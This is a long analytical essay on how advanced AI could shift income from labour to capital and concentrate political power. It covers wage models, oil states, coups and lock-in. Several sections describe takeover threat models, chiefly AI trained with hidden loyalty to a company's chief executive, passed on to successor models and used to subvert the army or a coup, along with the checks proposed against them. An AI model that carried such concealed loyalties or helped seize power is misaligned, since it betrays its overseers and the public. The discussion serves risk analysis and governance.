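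2. If σ is 0.5, that factor is 10,000. There is a hundred times as much capital, but each unit earns a ten-thousandth as much relative to wages, so capital's 50 cents shrinks to half a cent. The capital share falls to about 0.5 percent.
3. If σ is 2, the factor is only 10. Capital's 50 cents grows to $5, and the capital share rises to about 83 percent.

Most estimates of the past elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates, and *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) puts the elasticity at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other industrialised countries. These estimates are good evidence against Piketty's account of the past, but weak evidence about robots, because they are based on machines that needed people to run them.

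The same example also shows what happens to wages, if one uses the standard formula for an economy with a constant elasticity. Output per worker and the wage both start at 1:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output per worker | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 33% | 4.6 |
| 2 | 16 | 83% | 4.0 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 34 | 98% | 1.0 |

A falling labour share does not by itself mean falling wages. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 2, the labour share falls from 67 to 17 percent, yet wages quadruple. Workers earn more from this 17 percent than they would from 99.5 percent of a smaller output. Even when machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages stop rising but do not fall.

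### When wages would fall

The hourly wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If the share drops from 60 to 50 percent, wages still rise as long as output per hour grows by more than 20 percent. The American labour share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to official figures that Autor and Kausik cite. They estimate that the share's decline since 1954 accounted for about 16 percent of the growth in American wages, and that a further decline would raise average wages in all twelve countries they studied.

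The size of that effect is doubtful. Autor and Kausik's formula uses the logarithm of dollars of capital per hour worked, and measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars could reverse the result. They also assume competition. They expect wages to fall too where the labour share falls because companies have gained market power, which matters a great deal if one company owns the best AI.

Wages could also fall in competitive markets if AI replaced people easily enough. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share of income whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1. It lowers wages only above a higher threshold, about 3 if a third of all income goes to the owners of ordinary equipment. Between 1 and 3, workers receive a smaller share of income but higher wages.

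In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how wages depend on the speed of automation relative to the accumulation of capital. In their model, production requires many small tasks, and machines gradually become able to do more of them. Wages are high while important tasks still need people and capital is plentiful, because workers are then scarce. But if machines become able to do new tasks faster than owners can build more machines, too many workers compete for the tasks that remain. Wages can then collapse before automation is complete, and they recover only if hard-to-automate tasks remain and capital catches up.

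Once machines can do every job, no worker can earn more than it costs to rent a machine that does the same work. Jackson and Kanik's model has this limit for workers whom machines can replace. If the rent of a delivery robot falls from $30 a day to $3, so does the wage of a courier who delivers as many parcels, however rich the economy has become. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within 5. Output grows about ten times as fast as usual, and wages collapse in both cases.

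Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also expects labour's share of income to approach zero, because computing power can grow almost without limit, unlike the number of human brains. But he argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn more.

The argument depends on what the people in that zone would have to work with. Restrepo compares the future with an economy in which people work without any computing power, so they lose nothing when the owners of computing power use it elsewhere. But a lorry driver today earns a good wage partly because someone lends her a lorry. If lorries drive themselves, the owner has no reason to lend her one, and people in the zone would have to start with handcarts. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if the zone also needs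 land or other scarce resources for which AI companies can outbid it. He thinks AI would help to expand the supply of energy and usable land, which would limit the damage.

Average wages can also hide large losses. In Restrepo's model, workers whose last task is automated can suffer a sudden pay cut, while those whose tasks AI can't yet do earn a large premium.

### Who would receive the income instead

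If wages mattered less, people would depend more on what they owned. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept in *Life after work* that full automation would probably make wages collapse, but they expect most people to be much better off because people also earn money from investments. Their company, Mechanize, stands to gain from automating work. Their argument applies only to people with investments, and about 25 percent of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

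Trammell and Patel calculate that if all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the American Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the same as for wealth. The highest income Gini any country has recorded is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

People own very different assets. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, typically their own home. Company shares would probably gain much more from automation than a modest house, which does not help build robots. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares and the bottom half own 1 percent, so Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for shares is well over 0.9.

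The gap could then keep growing. Suppose two families both earn 20 percent a year on their capital, but the first reinvests 90 percent of that income and the second reinvests 50 percent. After thirty years, the first family's capital has multiplied about 143 times and the second's about 17 times, while a third family that started with no capital still has none. The second family is far richer than before, but the ratio of its capital to the first family's has fallen to about an eighth of its starting value.

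Trammell and Patel also worried that the fastest-growing AI companies were private, so ordinary savers couldn't buy their shares. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have since listed. That weakens the concern, though Anthropic was already worth about $1.5 trillion when the public could first buy its shares.

Poor countries would face a similar problem. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich ones, because importing machines and know-how made their many poorly equipped workers much more productive. If machines can run without workers, a large workforce no longer attracts investment. Countries' relative incomes would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with. Income from natural resources wouldn't make up the difference, because it is only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

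Amodei dreams of 20 percent annual growth in the developing world, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to today's American income per head in about twenty years. If the United States grew at the same rate, its own income per head would by then be about $2.9 million. Africans would be able to buy what Americans buy now, which would be an enormous improvement. But Americans could still outbid them for anything scarce, including the most advanced treatment in its first years.

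### Would people still pay for human work?

Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, doubts that people would run out of work. In 1810, farming employed 81 percent of working Americans. Two centuries later it employed about 1 percent, and the rest worked in jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He offers his own trade, podcasting, as one that didn't exist thirty years ago. He also thinks people want things from other people and prefer human lovers to robots, and he expects AI art to make human art more valuable.

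The history of automation is weaker evidence than it seems that displaced workers will find new jobs, because displaced farm workers moved into jobs that machines couldn't do. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, which summarises a talk by Korinek, argues that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. It did so in the past, while production needed people. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, warns that AI could end the two centuries in which automation and average wages rose together.

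People's preference for dealing with other people is a better argument, and even a small preference could support a lot of paid work. If output grew sixteenfold and people spent 5 percent of it on things they wanted a person to do, they would spend 80 percent of today's entire output on human work. American workers now receive about 60 percent of output. Korinek and Suh similarly find that wages could keep growing if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest and judge, for people even though machines could do them.

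But the money might reach very few people. One podcaster can entertain millions, while a nurse can look after only a few patients at a time. And people may care less than they expect about whether a human does the work. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it wasn't human. I suspect few would, and a hospital that employed people for their warmth would probably still let the AI choose the treatment.

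Jobs of this kind would also give people less leverage than jobs do now. If every podcaster went on strike, the power stations would keep running and the government would still collect taxes from the AI companies. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but in the world he describes it would carry on without us.

### How far the labour share would fall, and who would pay a capital tax

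In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI may raise the share of income that goes to capital but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. He argues that this would require either that people have no advantage in any task or that capital grows faster than labour without end. Fast progress makes endless growth harder because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, a new machine has to earn 33 percent a year to be worth building. Capital keeps accumulating only if new machines can earn that much however many already exist. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with a capital share of 70 or 80 percent.

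Mowshowitz thinks this misses the point, since the essay assumes that machines have completely replaced people. For a family without savings, what its members can earn matters more than whether the capital share is 80 or 100 percent. But the difference could matter politically, because if people still did a fifth of the valuable work, they could withhold it.

Albrecht also warns that taxing capital would hurt workers while their labour still has value. Suppose savers insist on 5 percent a year after tax and depreciation. Without a tax, a $100,000 machine must earn $5,000 a year after depreciation. If the government takes half of that income, the machine must earn $10,000, so nobody builds the machines that would have earned $7,000. Workers who would have used them produce less and earn less. Owners couldn't avoid a worldwide tax by moving their capital abroad, but they could still save less.

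This is a serious objection to taxing capital heavily while most people still work with machines. It is much weaker once machines work without people, because slower accumulation of capital then reduces wages only slightly and the tax can fund an income for workers. It is also weaker when the owner is a monopolist. If he earns 50 percent a year on a machine he would have built for a 5 percent return, the government can tax much of the difference without stopping him from building it.

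Trammell and Patel recommend a capital tax even though they admit it would slow growth. They think redistribution would be easier for democracies in some ways, because democracies would no longer need to reward hard work and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Enforcing the tax would be harder. If capital earned 100 percent a year and owners sent all new investment to a low-tax country, that country would have at least twice as much capital as its rival within a year. At a 5 percent return, this would take roughly a decade.

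### Whether shares would protect their owners

People who expect to live on their shares assume that they will keep them, and Mowshowitz collects several objections to this assumption. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence, compares relying on human property law to waving a written claim of ownership at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, observes that property rights have not survived changes this large in the past. Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, thinks that putting faith in AI shares is wishful thinking, only slightly less naive than believing that one's labour will always be valuable.

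Mowshowitz adds that the law would have to decide whether AIs may own property. He argues that if allowed to, they would invest better than people and gradually acquire nearly everything, but that a ban would make it awkward for them to do business. Ben Thompson also finds it odd to imagine that AI this powerful would still be under human control and subject to the property law of 2025, though he expects people to change the law as goods become abundant, which could help those who own little.

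A small shareholder could lose out even if people fully controlled every AI. Suppose a retired teacher owns 100 of a company's million shares, and the founder issues himself nine million more for almost nothing. Her stake falls from 0.01 percent to 0.001 percent. Today she could join other shareholders in suing him, and a court would probably stop him. Her shares are therefore worth something only as long as the founder has to obey the court, which depends more on politics than on economics.

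### What oil has done to governments

Countries that depend on oil revenue are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes, and the intelligence curse argument relies on this comparison. In the best-known study of oil and democracy, published in 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. He suggested that rulers with oil money could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for large security forces, and that their people were less likely to move into the industrial and service jobs that help workers organise.

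Comparing countries in this way can mislead, because oil states may have been undemocratic for other reasons. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. In a 2011 article, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the 19th century, to see whether they became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no sign of this, and some of their results even suggested that resources had helped democracy.

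Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect began only around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and after that, oil-rich dictatorships were less likely to become democracies. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil in the ground does little political harm until the ruler controls the income. But their reply relies on a shorter period, and many of the oil states in it are Arab monarchies with much else in common.

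Overall, the evidence suggests that oil money helps existing rulers stay in power more than it turns democracies into dictatorships. That is mildly good news for rich democracies, which would already have elections and courts when they began receiving income from AI.

Norway is the most encouraging case. It had been a democracy for decades before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a fund for the public. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their government still needs them. Norway shows that a good democracy can manage sudden wealth, but staying a democracy would be harder if people's work were no longer needed.

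Alaska shows that a legal right to some of the money doesn't guarantee people a set amount, even when they can vote out politicians who cut their payments. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to create a permanent fund from oil revenue, and the fund has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. When oil prices fell, the governor cut the 2016 payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017. In 2018 voters elected a governor who promised to restore the full dividend, but the legislature has usually paid less.

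The Gulf monarchies come closest to a world in which rulers don't need most citizens' work. Many citizens receive free health care and education, generous subsidies and comfortable government jobs, and few pay income tax. But they have much less political power. Kuwait had the strongest elected parliament in the region until its emir suspended it in 2024. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia, evidently fearing unrest, announced about $130 billion in extra benefits. It also sent troops to help Bahrain's monarchy, which crushed the protests there.

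Migrants make up nearly nine-tenths of Qatar's population, and the economy would stop without them, yet they receive far less from the state than citizens do. An employer can send one worker home and hire another, so being needed as a group isn't enough to secure good treatment. Citizens, meanwhile, can receive a lot even when their work isn't needed. Nationality, kinship and the ruler's fear of his own people all seem to matter, and pessimists who explain generosity only by the need for labour leave these out.

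### Why elites shared the vote

In an influential explanation of how ordinary people gained power, Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that European elites extended the vote in the 19th century because they feared revolution and because no other concession would have been believable.

Suppose workers can organise a serious revolt only about one year in ten, perhaps after a bad harvest. In that year, landowners would readily promise them £10 a year for ever. But once the danger passes, the landowners have no reason to keep paying, and the workers know it. Giving workers the vote makes the payments more secure, because they can then vote for the £10 even in years when they can't threaten a revolt.

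Britain fits this account fairly well. Parliament widened the vote in 1832 after riots at home and a revolution in France. In the riots of 1830, farm workers smashed threshing machines, and the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to these riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform the next year. But fear doesn't explain everything. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue that many members of the British elite wanted a wider electorate because it would reward politicians for building sewers and other public works rather than for handing out favours. And most countries gave women the vote without any threat of a women's revolution.

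If elites extended the vote mainly because they feared revolt, AI that could prevent any revolt would end that fear. The AI's owners would then have less reason to tolerate the voting rights people already have, especially if voters demanded a large share of the owners' income. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory implies that elites are more tempted to overthrow a democracy when inequality is high, because redistribution then costs them more.

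Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power because they are able to disrupt things, as well as because they are useful. They suggest that societies could deliberately preserve some of this power for ordinary citizens, much as people took up exercise when they stopped doing physical work. Kulveit thinks this would fail because threats to people matter less to a state that runs on machines, and a government that feared disruption by its citizens would have a motive to watch them closely or keep their numbers down. His objection seems right about violence, but it is less convincing against peaceful disruption as long as some important systems still depend on people's cooperation.

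### People whom rich countries already support

Trammell and Ho find a more hopeful precedent in the large payments that essentially every developed country makes to people whose labour employers don't value much, including the elderly, the disabled and the very poor. They see no law of nature that would stop such support from continuing indefinitely. OECD members spend about a fifth of their GDP on public social programmes, and pensions are the biggest item.

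However, most of these recipients have other kinds of leverage. Pensioners vote in large numbers. If the state didn't support them, their children would have to, and their children work, pay taxes and vote too. Most workers also expect to grow old, so voting for pensions protects their own future income. None of this would apply to an owner asked to support people whose position he will never be in.

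Foreign aid is one test of how much leverage matters, because the recipients can't vote in the donor countries and few voters there have relatives among them. In 2024 the main donor countries gave about 0.33 percent of their national income in official aid, although many of the recipients were much poorer than any pensioner in Denmark. This suggests that need alone doesn't attract much money. But voters may also give less to foreigners because they feel closer to their fellow citizens, in which case the owners of a superintelligence might feel closer to their fellow citizens too.

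Children are a better test, because they are citizens but can't vote. The economist Grant Miller studied what happened when American states gave women the vote, mostly in the 1910s. Scientists had already discovered that germs cause disease. Soon after women could vote, local spending on public health rose, and much of it paid for campaigns that taught families to boil milk and wash their hands. Miller estimates that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 percent once mothers could vote, or about 20,000 fewer deaths a year. The children's economic value hadn't changed, but politicians now had to please more voters who cared about them.

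Miller's study partly supports Trammell and Ho by showing that votes can protect people who do no paid work. It also suggests that this protection can depend on someone else's influence. Today a disabled man may have a sister who pays taxes and votes. If AI took over all work, she would also live on public support, and they would both depend on elections no longer backed by the influence of workers or taxpayers.

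Trammell and Ho describe another way support could last. A rich person who cheats on his taxes faces a legal system that the other rich pay for, and they keep paying because the same system would punish them if they stopped. Owners could therefore go on enforcing transfers against one another even if nobody else had any leverage. But Trammell and Ho admit that the arrangement could break down after a shock or if the owners renegotiated it, and five owners could renegotiate it more easily than five million.

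The first people to lose their jobs to AI would still have working relatives and neighbours, who could vote and strike on their behalf. A government's good treatment of this first group would therefore be weak evidence of how it would treat everyone once nobody's work was needed. But this early period would also be the group's best chance to win legal rights to an income.

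## How ownership could turn into lasting political control

A legal right to an income is useful only if the state can enforce it, and so far states have been much more powerful than company owners. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who controlled the oil company Yukos, was the richest man in Russia when police arrested him in 2003. The government controlled the police, the courts and the prisons, and within a few years he was in a Siberian prison camp and a state-owned firm had most of Yukos.

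Even the largest companies are small next to the world economy. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company earns as much as 1 percent of world GDP, and no country accounts for more than a quarter of it. Amodei imagined AI and related companies taking in $3 trillion a year, which would still be less than 3 percent of world GDP.

### What separates a rich company from a ruler

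A company can rule if it has an army. The East India Company had about 260,000 soldiers in 1803, roughly twice as many as the British army, and it governed much of India. But it needed those soldiers to obey, and in 1857 many of them rebelled. It also depended on a charter from Parliament, and Parliament took away its territories the next year. The owner of a superintelligence would be in a stronger position than the company was if no rival could catch up, if machines did the fighting, and if the state couldn't or wouldn't step in.

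The leading AI companies are now only a few months apart, but that gap could become enormous if AI began to speed up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, is most worried about what this would do to defence. Software developers already need AI to find and fix flaws fast enough, and auditors may come to need it against fraud, and the police against drones. If only one company's AI were good enough, the army and the police would depend on that company. The company could sell them an AI that secretly put the company's chief executive's orders first. It could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to design weapons. Cotra stresses that all this depends on how fast AI improves.

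Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would remove an old obstacle to lasting control, rulers' dependence on people who may betray them. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains that a dictator needs police officers, censors and administrators, any of whom may steal, lie or plot against him. The able ones are the most dangerous, because a general who wins wars can also lead a coup. Dictators therefore tend to choose loyal people over competent ones, and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier think dictators could be tempted to use AI to escape this problem, by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

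Gunitsky doubts that it would go smoothly. China tried the first method with an anti-corruption system called Zero Trust, which cross-referenced government records to flag suspicious officials. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported that some local governments had switched it off. Officials can obstruct the systems used to monitor them as long as they still run those systems. A superintelligence that needed no officials would be harder to obstruct.

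The state might fail to step in because the company had better weapons, but it might also have stopped wanting to. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar imagines an America in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins. Meanwhile a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe. (The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could end in a similar place without anyone seizing power.)

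The government might instead become the company's partner. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) sees a step toward this in the accord that President Trump signed with six technology companies in September 2026. The accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties. This weak agreement shows that a government may prefer partnership to supervision, though it is far from a plan to rule together.

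### How AI could make a coup easier

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly or held back. Enough legislators got into the building to vote against martial law less than three hours after he declared it. Robots that did exactly what the president told them might have kept the legislators out.

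Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar worry about cases like this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. The report describes three ways AI could let someone seize power without many accomplices, and proposes checks on each:

| What makes a coup easier | An example | Checks the report proposes |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is openly loyal to one person | a president's robot soldiers obey him even when his order is illegal | rules that make official AI refuse to help with a coup, and no single person in charge of all military AI |
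| AI with a hidden loyalty | the army buys an AI that secretly serves the developer's chief executive | outside experts inspect how developers train their models, and tight security stops anyone from altering a model alone |
| Exclusive access to very capable AI | a few executives can plan, hack and design weapons far better than anyone else | developers disclose what their AI can do and share it with several parts of government, which buy from more than one company |

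An AI that is secretly loyal to a few people can pass that loyalty on if it helps to train the next model, and the loyalty could end up in every system a country uses. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner (2025) describes a scenario in which a chief executive subverts the training of his company's AI in this way. Kastner's proposed remedies include oversight by several parties and ending unmonitored administrative access to the strongest models.

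These checks would work best if developers and governments adopted them well before anyone was tempted to cheat. Some are also hard to carry out. For example, nobody yet has a reliable test for a loyalty that a clever developer has hidden in an AI. Even an AI that refuses illegal orders is of limited use against a president who first persuades a loyal parliament to change the law.

Wider access can also conflict with safety. Cotra would require companies to sell any model they use internally, so that nobody had a secret advantage. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, this rule would have forced it to sell the model anyway or stop using it internally. Stopping might be the right choice, but a company in a close race would be very reluctant to do it. Cotra's other proposal, training AI to obey the law rather than the company, avoids this problem. Both proposals would need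 an outside body to check compliance.

### The 23 percent estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous essay published in Forethought's newsletter, is the most detailed recent attempt to estimate how likely these outcomes are. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. Someone who gave those two assumptions together a 50 percent chance would put the risk from such takeovers at about 12 percent.

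The essay divides the risk into routes and gives each a probability. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and the head of a democratic government teaming up with a leading AI company. Most of the total probability comes from routes that involve a head of government. Routes led by company heads alone add up to about 8 percent, mainly because a company's own government could notice the company's growing power and step in.

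On these numbers, a private owner acting without a head of government accounts for roughly a third of the danger. That may understate how much ownership matters, because a president who wants to seize power with a company's help needs someone at the company to agree. The president has to persuade only one person if that person can agree on the company's behalf. If the decision needs a board, a regulator and several hundred engineers, any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist.

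The 23 percent is the author's judgement, based on direct guesses and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses. The author gives wide ranges, and there is no record of past superintelligences to test the estimate against. Small changes in such guesses can also change the result a great deal. Suppose a takeover requires four steps, each with the same chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened. Sensible people could easily put that chance anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. The chance of all four happening is less than 1 percent if each has a 30 percent chance, about 6 percent if each has a 50 percent chance, and 24 percent if each has a 70 percent chance.

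The essay is therefore more useful for comparing routes to lasting control than for its total estimate. It claims that governments are a greater danger than companies because governments, unlike companies, already have armies, and readers can examine that reason for themselves. The total estimate mainly shows that someone who has thought about the problem in detail considers it likely enough to plan for.

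*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Those with relevant expertise put the chance of catastrophic harm from "power centralization" by 2030 at 18 percent on average (95 percent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8 percent). Their estimate fell to 11 percent if companies and governments took practical precautions. Among all the experts, 23.5 percent named it as one of their three greatest worries.

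These figures cover much more than rule by 25 people. The survey's definition included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and it counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. Still, the survey suggests that the worry extends well beyond a few writers on superintelligence.

### Who would stop a private owner

Many people think a company that tried to rule would fail, because governments, rivals, its own staff and foreign states would all have reasons to stop it. A government can freeze a company's bank accounts, cut off its electricity or arrest its executives. It would also probably notice the attempt early. American officials negotiated several rounds with Anthropic before accepting the release of its Fable 5 model, according to *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay by the policy writer Anton Leicht. Voters can push governments to do more. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia,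 Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the Democrats, who will retake Congress next year, say the growth of AI demands action.

Rival companies would have strong reasons to warn the authorities, and they could hire away the leading company's researchers. Foreign states might cut off its supply of chips, since one Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from Taiwan. A nuclear-armed government that feared being ruled by an American chief executive could threaten to destroy the company's data centres.

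Employees have shown that they can overturn a board's decision. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days. This is good evidence that an AI company couldn't yet run without its staff. But it gives little reason to think staff would restrain a chief executive, because they used their power to reinstate one against the board that was supposed to supervise him.

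Citizens might also become better at resisting. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that cheap AI could help ordinary people check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. Page also considers a darker future in which the state uses AI to watch everyone. Checking claims helps voters while their votes count, but it can't stop a government from using drones against them.

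The opposing view is convincing about a company that tried to take over in 2026, but weaker for later years, because the same AI that made a takeover possible could also replace the employees, outdo the rivals and find ways round a shortage of imported chips. The view also assumes that people able to stop a takeover would notice it in time. In Qureshi's summary of the interview, Hadshar is concerned that checks and balances designed for human speed may not keep up with AI. A court that takes eighteen months to hear a case would be little use if the AI's abilities doubled every month.

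### Moving the power to the state

If the government is the main check on a company's power, perhaps it should own or control the AI itself. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* weakly favors a government-led project and gives a serious reason for it. Shareholders' meetings and boards of directors were not designed to govern political power and have never been tested at it. By default, a private AI would answer to the chief executive or to the company's own rules. If it answered to the chief executive, he could become an autocrat in practice. Even if it answered to the board, he might outwit the directors or win them over.

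Leicht thinks the American state will take control whether or not that is wise. States have taken control of powerful technologies before, such as tanks, missiles and supercomputers. They failed to suppress strong encryption in the 1990s because anyone could copy the software. Frontier AI is easier to control because it needs vast data centres, huge investments and a friendly government. Officials could begin without a new law by asking developers to consult them, and nervous developers would mostly agree. One reader of Cotra's essay also predicts that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than rule by a company.

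Leicht also explains why the arrangement could last. Technologies usually spread because copying them is cheaper than inventing them. A state with the best AI could use it to watch for imitators, monitor every advanced chip and widen its lead. If it did, the technology wouldn't spread, and whoever ran the state's AI could stay in charge.

So state control could easily move the concentration of power rather than reduce it, because a head of government who already has an army would also get the AI. At present, the president has an army but no AI comparable to the company's, and the company has no army, so each limits the other. Putting the army and the AI under one person would remove one of the few checks that nobody had to design.

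Secrecy would increase the risk of lasting political control. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. A secret AI project might have no better oversight, and its owners could use a superintelligence to run a police force, which they couldn't do with an atomic bomb.

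Leicht accepts that the security risks are real. He would divide control between intelligence agencies and civilian ones, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside bodies. Suppose the president could order the AI to defend the country's networks but needed a judge's approval to use it against citizens, and Congress could inspect the logs. A president who wanted to misuse the AI would need accomplices in other branches, much as presidents do now. The plan is better than either private or presidential control, though it depends on Congress having staff who understand what they are inspecting.

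Amodei, who runs one of the companies in question, wants some kind of joint oversight by several democracies rather than by one country. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes him telling CBS that he worried a single government could abuse the technology "just as easily as a single company could". He expected joint oversight to take years. The article objects that he has already decided for everyone that companies should build the technology, and that the public gets a say only afterwards. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that joint oversight would be worse than what exists now. The more practical problem is that the technology may be built before the democracies agree on how to oversee it.

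### Would a ruler without rivals be kind?

Some people think this matters less than it seems, because a ruler with complete power might rule well. On this view, dictators are cruel largely because they are afraid. A ruler who loses power may die along with his family, so he jails critics and keeps capable people weak. If a superintelligence made him perfectly safe, he would no longer need to. It would also give him excellent advice, and he could make billions of people happy by asking it to. Most people feel more goodwill than malice towards strangers, so most would presumably ask.

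Optimists of this kind add that a ruler who wants real affection can't get it by terrorising people. They also compare rule by one person with the alternative they fear most, a world where everyone has an AI powerful enough to attack everyone else. Peace in that world, they argue, could depend on the worst of eight billion people, while a randomly chosen ruler would probably be of about average character.

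A real ruler wouldn't be chosen at random, though. Ruthless people are more likely to seek power and often better at getting it, although a reputation for being trustworthy helps too. The optimists' argument therefore fits a chief executive who gained control of the world by accident much better than one who seized it in a planned coup.

People who are safe from physical danger still care what others think. Many rich people with nothing to fear spend their evenings arguing with critics online. A ruler might keep his subjects well fed and healthy but have the AI rewrite their schoolbooks so that children grew up admiring him, and he might even consider this generous. A ruler who believed his own religion was the way to happiness might give believers larger houses and longer lives than everyone else, and see this as encouragement rather than as punishment of nonbelievers.

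Comfort also seems unlikely to improve people. A three-year-old whose every wish came true would probably not grow into a thoughtful adult, because much of growing up is being told no by other people. A ruler's AI could refuse his requests, but only if he let it. He might ask it to make him wiser, but if he first asked it to remove his doubts, he might never see a need to become wiser.

Even a kind ruler has only one set of values. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that concentrated power would mean fewer value systems among the people who shape the future. This has some benefits, but it removes the chance of what philosophers call moral trade. Suppose one group cares most about protecting wild places and another about ending animal farming. If both have some power, the first can support a ban on factory farms in return for a larger nature reserve, and each gets most of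 what it wanted. If a single ruler cares about neither goal, both groups lose, even if he means no harm.

Nobody has ever had unlimited power and no rivals, so nobody knows how such a person would behave. Historical dictators are imperfect evidence because all of them had enemies, and psychological studies of ordinary people are weak evidence about someone whom no one can refuse. With so little evidence, it matters a great deal whether a mistake can be undone.

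### Why lock-in makes a mistake costly

Lock-in is a distribution of power that ordinary political means can no longer undo. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* includes a similar idea in its definition, which requires that most people lose their power and that the new order sustains itself. Past dictatorships ended when the ruler died without a capable heir, when his generals turned on him, when the public revolted or when a foreign army invaded. AI could make all of these less likely. An AI could go on enforcing a ruler's instructions after his death, and machines that replaced his generals wouldn't turn on him unless someone made them. Surveillance could stop a revolt before it began, and a ruler of the whole world would have no foreign enemies.

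Suppose one ruler in four is bad. In a country that can remove its rulers, bad ones last 4 years on average and good ones 12. For every bad ruler there are three good ones, who govern for 36 years in total, so the country has a bad ruler a tenth of the time, or about 100 years in a thousand. If the first ruler stays in power throughout, there is a one in four chance that all thousand years are bad, which averages out to 250 bad years.

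The optimists' best argument is that a good ruler who could never be removed would spare people the hundred bad years. But on these numbers, the gamble is worth taking only if one is more than 90 percent sure in advance that the ruler will be good. Ideas of what is good also change. A well-meaning ruler in 1700 might have kept slavery for ever because he saw nothing wrong with it, and people today could also be making mistakes they can't see.

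### Bostrom's case for open investment

If nobody can be that sure of a ruler, it makes sense to spread control before anyone gains that much power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes a modest way to do this, called "open global investment". Companies would keep building the AI, but people, pension funds and governments all over the world could buy their shares. The host government would still regulate the companies and could stop them from releasing an unsafe product. In return, it would promise not to seize them, tax them punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

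Bostrom prefers this model for three main reasons. Property law is old and widely respected, so it may hold up better under strain than a newly invented institution. Powerful people who own shares would lose money if a government or a founder discarded the rules. And the model is close to what already exists, which matters if time is short. He also hopes that a country such as China would feel less need to race against an American company if it could own part of that company. He suggests that a limit on any one country's stake might be as high as 20 percent.

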